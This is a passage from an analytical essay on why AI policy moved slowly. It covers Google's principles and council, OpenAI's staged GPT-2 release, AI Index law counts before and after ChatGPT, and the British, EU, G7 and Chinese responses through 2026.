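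Critics noted that Google would decide what counted as harm or as a norm, and that nobody outside the company could check. But the principles did affect at least one decision, Google's withdrawal in October 2018 from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but added that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may have given up less than it appeared to. The pledge applied only to Google, so the Pentagon could still buy elsewhere, and other companies took over the work on Maven.

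Google could also withdraw its promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, because it did not have to hold a vote. In February 2025 it removed the list of technologies it would not build. Demis Hassabis and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside group of eight that would meet four times that year to advise the company on its principles. Its members included Joanna Bryson, Luciano Floridi and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher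 Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

Google had sensible grounds for appointing members with different politics. A council whose members all shared the politics of Google's staff would have carried less weight with the rest of the country, including the Republicans who then ran the White House. The employees answered that someone who opposed equal rights for transgender people should not advise on whether AI treated them fairly. Both arguments were about who should sit on the council, which collapsed before anyone could find out whether Google would listen to it. It had no power to examine or stop particular projects, so even without the dispute it would have depended on what managers chose to show it.

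Judging by these two episodes, Google's employees influenced its conduct more than any legislature did in 2018 and 2019. They had leverage that officials lacked, because skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But they could restrain Google only while they were hard to replace, and only on matters they felt strongly about.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not publish the full model. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or produce spam. Miles Brundage, who had led the report on malicious uses of AI, had joined OpenAI by then and worked on its release policy. OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse.

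Researchers at Cornell University helped by asking people how credible they found news stories written by three of the versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step made little difference to readers, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full model. OpenAI also said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Another group of partners, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, but did not consider it accurate enough to rely on without other evidence.

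Many AI researchers disliked the decision. They could not test OpenAI's claims without the model, and some suspected that the talk of danger was a way to attract publicity. Newspapers had reported that the program was too dangerous to release. The delay also did not stop others from reproducing the model. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

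OpenAI's defenders could reply that the nine-month delay might have helped if the fears were right and did little harm otherwise. It gave researchers time to study detection and let OpenAI practise a procedure before it had a more dangerous model. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence for either side, because the model may have been harmless or would-be misusers may have needed more than a few months. Text generators have since become far more capable, and people have used them in real influence campaigns, so the worry was reasonable, even if it was early for GPT-2.

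No official took part in the decision, and no law required OpenAI to consult one. When it introduced GPT-3 the next year, OpenAI again chose who could use the model, this time by keeping it on its own computers and selling access. Controlling access both protected the public and earned money, so it is hard to tell how cautious OpenAI would have been if caution had been expensive.

### The attempts compared

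| Attempt | Time taken | Result | Who could stop it | What it suggests about slow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN weapons talks | 13 years so far | Voluntary principles | Any of 128 countries | Rivalry matters most where each rival has a veto |
| New York task force | 27 months from bill to report | Recommendations and a new post | Agencies that held the information | Vague terms and poor access to information cause delay |
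| San Francisco ban | Four months | Binding rule for city departments | A majority of the board | A narrow rule can pass quickly if it costs little |
| EU draft AI Act | 50 months from resolution to draft | Proposed law | The Commission, which alone could propose it | A broad law needs political will, but not a disaster |
| Google's principles | About two months from the staff letter | Voluntary pledge, withdrawn in part in 2025 | Google's managers | Owners can act fast and reverse themselves just as easily |
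| GPT-2 | Nine months | Delayed release | OpenAI | Officials had no part in decisions about new models |

The pacing problem explains little in any of these cases. The speed of technological change did not cause Russia's objection to the word "negotiate" or the New York agencies' reluctance to list their software. Definitions caused trouble in Geneva and New York, but San Francisco avoided the difficulty by regulating a single technology, and the Commission reduced it by attaching duties to uses. Vagueness seems to have been an obstacle that determined legislators could get around and that those who preferred to wait found convenient.

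These cases are not a representative sample. They are famous and well documented, usually because something dramatic happened, and each led to a written proposal. Worries that never produced a bill, a petition or a committee left few records, though they may have been the most common kind. All the national and local examples are American or European. A ban on a city's own departments is also a much smaller achievement than a law for 27 countries, so comparing how quickly they passed makes San Francisco look more effective than it was.

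The cases are also not independent. Meredith Whittaker helped to organise the protests at Google while she sat on New York's task force, and Floridi belonged to both the EU's expert group and Google's council. With so few cases and so many possible causes, researchers can show that an explanation fails in a particular case, but they cannot measure how much each cause mattered. To do that, they would need a larger comparison, for example between all the AI bills that passed in the American states over several years and all those that died in committee.

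## Comparison over time: policy before and after ChatGPT

Another way to test the explanations for slow policy is to follow the same governments over time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. No government had planned for it. If AI policy had been slow because the public rarely noticed AI, attention and lawmaking should both have risen faster after the release than before.

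Social scientists call an unplanned event a natural experiment if it affects some people and not others, which lets researchers compare the two groups. ChatGPT's release is a poor example because it affected almost everyone. Even in China and Russia, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, officials could read about it. Researchers can instead extend the earlier trend and look for a break, but this method is weaker. A break in 2023 could be due to ChatGPT or to events in the following months, such as the release of GPT-4 in March and scientists' public warnings that spring.

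### What the AI Index counts

The most widely quoted figures come from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), researchers searched the records of 127 countries for laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" and found one from 2016 and 37 from 2022. They also searched the proceedings of 81 legislatures, where mentions of AI grew nearly 6.5 times over the same years. Mentions in 2024 were more than nine times the 2016 level, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). American states passed one AI law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024.

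The definition of an AI-related law is broad. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) explains that a national law counts if it mentions AI anywhere in its title or text. A Kyrgyz law of 2022 qualified because it set up a park for creative industries, including AI. Among state laws, California's budget for 2022–23 qualified because it gave a university $1.3 million to improve a childcare centre, partly by developing an AI classroom.

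Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) sorts the 28 national laws of 2023 by their relevance to AI. Only two were mainly about AI, while 18 had significant provisions on it and eight mentioned it in passing.

### Growth before and after 2022

The 2024 edition allows the fairest comparison of national laws because it uses one method for the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Its chart shows 1, 3, 13, 12, 26, 30, 39 and 28 laws for 2016 to 2023. (These add up to 152, although the text gives a total of 148.) The rise from 1 law in 2016 to 39 in 2022 is compound growth of about 84 per cent a year.

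The next table shows the same calculation for four other measures. The figures in each row come from a single edition, and the spending figures are from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Measure | Edition | Average yearly growth, 2016 to 2022 | Change from 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National laws mentioning AI | 2024 | 84% | −28% |
| US federal regulations mentioning AI | 2024 | 59% | 56% |
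| US public spending on AI | 2026 | About 75% | 22% |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 2024 | About 33% | 74% |
| Witnesses at AI hearings in Congress | 2026 | 29% (from 2017) | 628% |

Attention to AI broke sharply from its earlier trend in 2023, but laws, regulations and spending did not. There were 2,175 mentions of AI that year, compared with about 1,660 if they had kept growing by a third a year. Congress heard 18 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2022 and 131 in 2023. American public spending on AI had already more than tripled between 2020 and 2022, and then its growth slowed.

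Growth in the number of laws looks enormous when it is measured from a single law. Measured from 2018, when there were 13, it was 32 per cent a year. At that rate there would have been about 51 laws in 2023, rather than 28. Laws also take time to pass, and many of those passed in 2023 were probably in preparation before ChatGPT was released.

Some of the effect may therefore have arrived later. By the 2025 edition's count, national laws rose from 30 in 2023 to 40 in 2024, still fewer than in 2022. American federal regulations rose from 25 to 59, and state laws more than doubled. Much of the state activity concerned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Only five states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and at least 12 more passed one that year.

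The rise in attention after ChatGPT may also be smaller than it looks. Mentions of AI in legislatures fell from 1,547 in 2021 to 1,340 in 2022, by the 2023 edition's count, so part of the rise in 2023 may have been a recovery.

Counts of AI bills in the US Congress are even easier to misread, because each Congress lasts two years and members introduce more of their bills in the first. Members proposed 134 AI bills in 2021 and 181 in 2023, both first years, an increase of 35 per cent. The number roughly doubled from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, but that compares the second year of one Congress with the first year of the next. The 2021 figure comes from the 2023 edition, but both editions give 88 for 2022, so they probably counted in much the same way. Congress passed only nine AI bills in 2022, one in 2023 and four in 2024.

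New national AI strategies peaked in 2019, well before ChatGPT. Of the 75 that the 2024 edition lists, 24 came out that year and only eight in 2023. The count of laws that restrict AI did not jump either, going from five in 2020 to six, seven and eight in the following years.

### Why the editions cannot be joined

It is tempting to take the earliest figures from one edition and the latest from another, but the researchers kept changing what they counted.

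| Edition | Places searched for laws | Laws in 2022 | Laws in 2023 | Mentions in 2022 | Mentions in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 127 countries | 37 | – | 1,340 | – |
| 2024 | 128 countries | 39 | 28 | 1,247 | 2,175 |
| 2025 | 114 countries | More than 40 | 30 | – | 1,557 |

The 2022 edition, summarised in Stanford HAI's *AI Policy and Governance*, covered just 25 countries. For the 2025 edition, the researchers dropped countries whose databases they could no longer use, and counted all the mentions in one legislative session as a single mention. Comparing the 2024 edition's figure for 2023 with the 2025 edition's figure for 2024 shows mentions falling by 13 per cent, whereas the 2025 edition's own figures for both years show a rise of 21 per cent.

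The 2026 edition covers only the G20 countries and uses a different database, Digital Policy Alert. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes a wider search, with terms such as "machine learning" and a check of each legal text. The change reduced Russia's total from 20 laws in the 2025 edition to five, although the new count covers an extra year. The method for counting state laws also changed. For the 2025 edition, the researchers added laws from a commercial tracker even if they never used the words "artificial intelligence", but for the 2026 edition they required those words again. The rise from 131 state laws in 2024 to 150 in 2025 is therefore not a reliable measure of growth.

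A count also gives every law the same weight. The totals in the 2025 edition include only laws passed by national legislatures, so they leave out the EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law in the world, and rules issued by Chinese ministries.

The count of American "regulations" has the opposite fault. It includes executive orders that remove rules, so it can rise whether regulation is increasing or decreasing. The White House issued 28 of the AI-related regulatory actions of 2025, and used one of them to tell agencies to suspend or rescind measures taken under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

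### Britain's change of course

The dates and texts of policy documents are better evidence of what ChatGPT changed than totals are. Britain's first official response was to carry on as before. In a white paper published on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the government proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles without a new law. The House of Lords committee had recommended much the same in 2018.

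Policy changed over the next ten weeks. In April the government set up a £100 million taskforce on large AI models. On 24 May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models.

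Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes this shift to ideas, arguing that policymakers changed their approach because they perceived a crisis and came to see AI as a threat to humanity. The order of events supports her. ChatGPT was already famous when the government wrote its white paper, so the product alone did not change the policy. Warnings about human extinction became prominent between the white paper and the summit.

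But Britain changed the focus of its AI policy and its institutions more than its law. The summit produced no binding rules, and companies made only a voluntary commitment to let governments test their models. The change was also partly reversible. In August 2024 a new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had promised for computing and AI projects, though it kept the institute. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries supported.

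### The G7 returns to Japan's idea

Japan proposed common AI principles to the G7 in 2016 and chaired the group again in 2023. The leaders began a process on generative AI at their Hiroshima summit that May, and by 30 October they had agreed on eleven principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced systems. Among other things, the code asks companies to test systems before release, report their limits and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

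Both results were voluntary, but the earlier attempt had taken three years to become the OECD's principles, and this one took five months. Public interest probably explains much of the difference. The diplomats also had less to invent because they built on the OECD's text.

In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2024) studied the Hiroshima process, the British summit and the OECD's reports on generative AI. She found that a few developed countries dominated this work and that officials mostly treated AI as a matter of managing risks. They seldom asked what the technology should be for, and they gave the public little part in deciding. Ulnicane sees this as a paradox, because so many people were using the technology. Schiff had found that the public played a similarly minor role in American documents from before 2021, so official habits changed very little in this respect after ChatGPT.

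### General-purpose AI in Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 based its duties on how AI is used, so it had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything. A common account is that ChatGPT took the EU by surprise and forced it to add them.

The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, had started to fill it a year before ChatGPT:

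1. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's presidency, proposed an article on general-purpose AI. It would have left most of these systems outside the Act unless somebody put them to a use that the Act covered.
2. In May 2022 France, which held the presidency next, proposed the reverse. Providers would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI if customers might use their systems in high-risk ways.
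3. In November 2022, under the Czech presidency, the governments' ambassadors approved a compromise. It kept the French idea, but the Commission would decide later how the requirements should apply. Providers could escape them by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith.
4. Ministers adopted this text on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release.

The Council had therefore recognized the problem but postponed the difficult part. Its definition of general-purpose AI covered systems for tasks such as translation, answering questions, and generating audio and video. The Future of Life Institute had been urging the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021.

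After ChatGPT, the rules became much more specific. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the makers of "foundation models", large models that other products run on. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted, preferring codes of conduct, partly because they wanted their own AI companies to compete. In December negotiators reached a deal that requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

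The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about 30 times as many as OpenAI needed for GPT-3. No known model had been trained with that many when the Commission wrote its draft. The duties took effect in August 2025, and a voluntary code explaining how to meet them came out a month earlier.

The EU would almost certainly have passed an AI Act without ChatGPT, since the draft and the Council's position already existed, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models would probably have been much weaker.

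China fits the same pattern. In January 2022, its internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters images, sound, video and text. It issued the final version on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and the rules took effect in January 2023. They required providers to verify users' identities and obtain consent before editing someone's face or voice.

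A second set of rules, on generative AI services, was released in draft in April 2023 and took effect that August. The final text was softer than the draft. The draft required companies to ensure that training data was true and accurate, while the final text required them to take effective measures to improve its quality. Officials hurried to regulate generative AI after ChatGPT became famous, but they also wanted Chinese firms to build similar products.

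### What became of the people

Many of those who had worked on AI governance in the 2010s had jobs in companies or governments by the time interest surged.

| Person | In the 2010s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Founded GovAI at Oxford | Leads work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Helped to found GovAI | Chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, then the prime minister's adviser on AI |
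| Miles Brundage | Led the report on malicious uses of AI | Worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, then founded an institute for auditing AI companies |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded the Cambridge centre on existential risk | Sat on the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI |
| Rashida Richardson | Wrote the history of New York's task force | Advised the White House science office |
| Meredith Whittaker | Co-founded AI Now | Advised the US Federal Trade Commission, then became president of Signal, a private messaging service |

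Some of these moves came before ChatGPT. In 2021 Dafoe joined DeepMind, Richardson joined the White House science office, and Whittaker began advising the commission. In October 2022 the science office published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which called for protection from biased algorithms and a human alternative to automated decisions. One of its main authors, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped build the research conference on fairness. The blueprint was not binding, and within a few months the warnings about much more powerful systems had overshadowed it.

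The list shows that governments and companies in 2023 could hire people who had thought about AI governance for years, whereas an official looking for such people in 2017 would have found very few. Because the list is a selection of successful people, it cannot show that a career in the field usually led to influence.

### What became of the ideas

Governments adopted outside testing more than any other early proposal. Researchers worried about bias and researchers worried about catastrophe had both called for it. After 2023, Britain, the United States, Japan and other countries set up institutes to test advanced models, and the EU made testing compulsory for the largest ones.

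Governments also revived the idea of an international scientific panel, which Canada and France had wanted in 2018. The Bletchley summit commissioned a report on AI safety from scientists nominated by about 30 countries, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved a UN scientific panel on AI.

Several American states were acting on concerns about existing AI before ChatGPT. In 2022 Vermont created a Division of Artificial Intelligence to review every AI system the state government built, bought or used, which was close to the inventory that New York's task force never obtained. Alabama barred its police from arresting anyone based only on a face recognition match. Spain passed a law the same year directing public bodies to limit bias in their algorithms "whenever technically feasible", which leaves officials to decide what is feasible.

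Broader rules against bias have been hard to put into effect. In May 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI in areas such as hiring, housing and medical care. A year later its legislators could not agree on amendments and delayed the law's main duties until mid-2026.

Other ideas gained little support. Brundage and Bryson had proposed a federal AI commission in 2016. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and a bill introduced the next month would have created a commission to design a regulatory framework. Congress created neither body. No government required companies to share windfall profits, and the European Parliament's idea of "electronic persons" was dropped.

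Policymakers were least likely to follow the advice drawn from the mathematical model of an AI race, which was to reduce hostility between rivals and merge their projects. In 2025, American executive orders made "global AI dominance" an aim of national policy.

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that groups worried about advanced AI used the policy window of 2022 badly. They asked for binding rules on dangers that had not yet appeared, so the burdens were immediate and the benefits invisible. They also acquired organised opponents. His main example is California's SB 1047, a bill on safety testing for the most advanced models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Leicht thinks the groups should have concentrated on building institutions such as the safety institutes, which met less resistance.

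Later events support only part of this argument. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as Leicht had feared. But the American safety institute proved little more durable than the order, since the new administration soon changed its name and mission. Exactly a year after the veto, California's governor signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents, and that protects whistleblowers. The failed bill may have created opponents, but it also gave legislators a draft to narrow. Leicht acknowledges that his case is weaker if AI's dangers arrive suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning.

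### Rival readings of the break

The simplest reading is that ChatGPT was a focusing event, though only in Schiff's loose sense, because the release itself caused no disaster. The strongest evidence is that the technology hardly changed with the release. ChatGPT ran on a model from a series that OpenAI had finished training early in 2022, and GPT-3 was already two years old. The change in November was that anybody could try the technology, including politicians who had ignored OpenAI's papers.

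Chatham House, a British think tank, lists conditions that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance. They include how people frame the incident, who has the authority to act, whether institutions for coordination exist, and whether the main actors' interests align. These conditions help to explain why ChatGPT's release had different results in Britain, the EU and the US. The British prime minister could call a summit on his own authority, and the EU already had a bill to amend. The US Congress held dozens of hearings, but it had no bill close to passing, and the parties did not agree.

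A second possibility is that officials responded to real progress. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in about the top tenth on a simulated American bar exam, whereas the model behind ChatGPT had scored in about the bottom tenth. Cheung (2024), in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, notes that the advances surprised even some experts. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers also expected advanced AI 13 years sooner than they had previously forecast. If specialists changed their minds that much, ministers were not simply following fashion. But progress alone does not explain the timing well, because GPT-3 was also a large advance and legislators barely noticed it.

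Leading scientists and companies also began to warn the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of them, Demis Hassabis, had thought in 2016 that it was too early for regulation.

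The warnings explain Britain's change of course better than ChatGPT's release does, but they are a much poorer guide to what governments did, since none imposed the proposed moratorium. The audience seems to have mattered as much as the message. A 2015 warning from the same institute, also signed by Hassabis, had led to research grants rather than hearings. By 2023, millions of people had used the kind of system that worried the signatories.

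The last interpretation is that ChatGPT received credit for laws that were already coming. This fits the EU's AI Act, China's first rules on synthetic media, the peak in national strategies in 2019 and the growth of American spending. It cannot explain the sevenfold rise in congressional witnesses within a year or the summit at Bletchley Park. It also leaves open what would have happened to the drafts without the surge of interest. Many proposals fail in committee, and the rules on general-purpose models nearly did too, despite worldwide attention.

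### How far AI is mainstream policy in late 2026

An issue is mainstream when it has regular attention from legislatures and senior ministers, its own budgets or agencies, and binding rules. The EU meets all three conditions. Its AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although the Commission proposed that November to delay the duties for high-risk uses. South Korea also has a general AI law, in force since January 2026. The United States meets the first two conditions. Congress heard 102 witnesses on AI in 2025, and public spending on AI reached almost $5.9 billion in 2024, far less than the $286 billion of private investment in 2025. Its rules are more uneven because Congress has passed no general AI law. The broadest duties come from states such as California, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice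 Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2024, legislators mentioned AI in 57 of the 75 places that Stanford's researchers searched. International agreements remain mostly voluntary.
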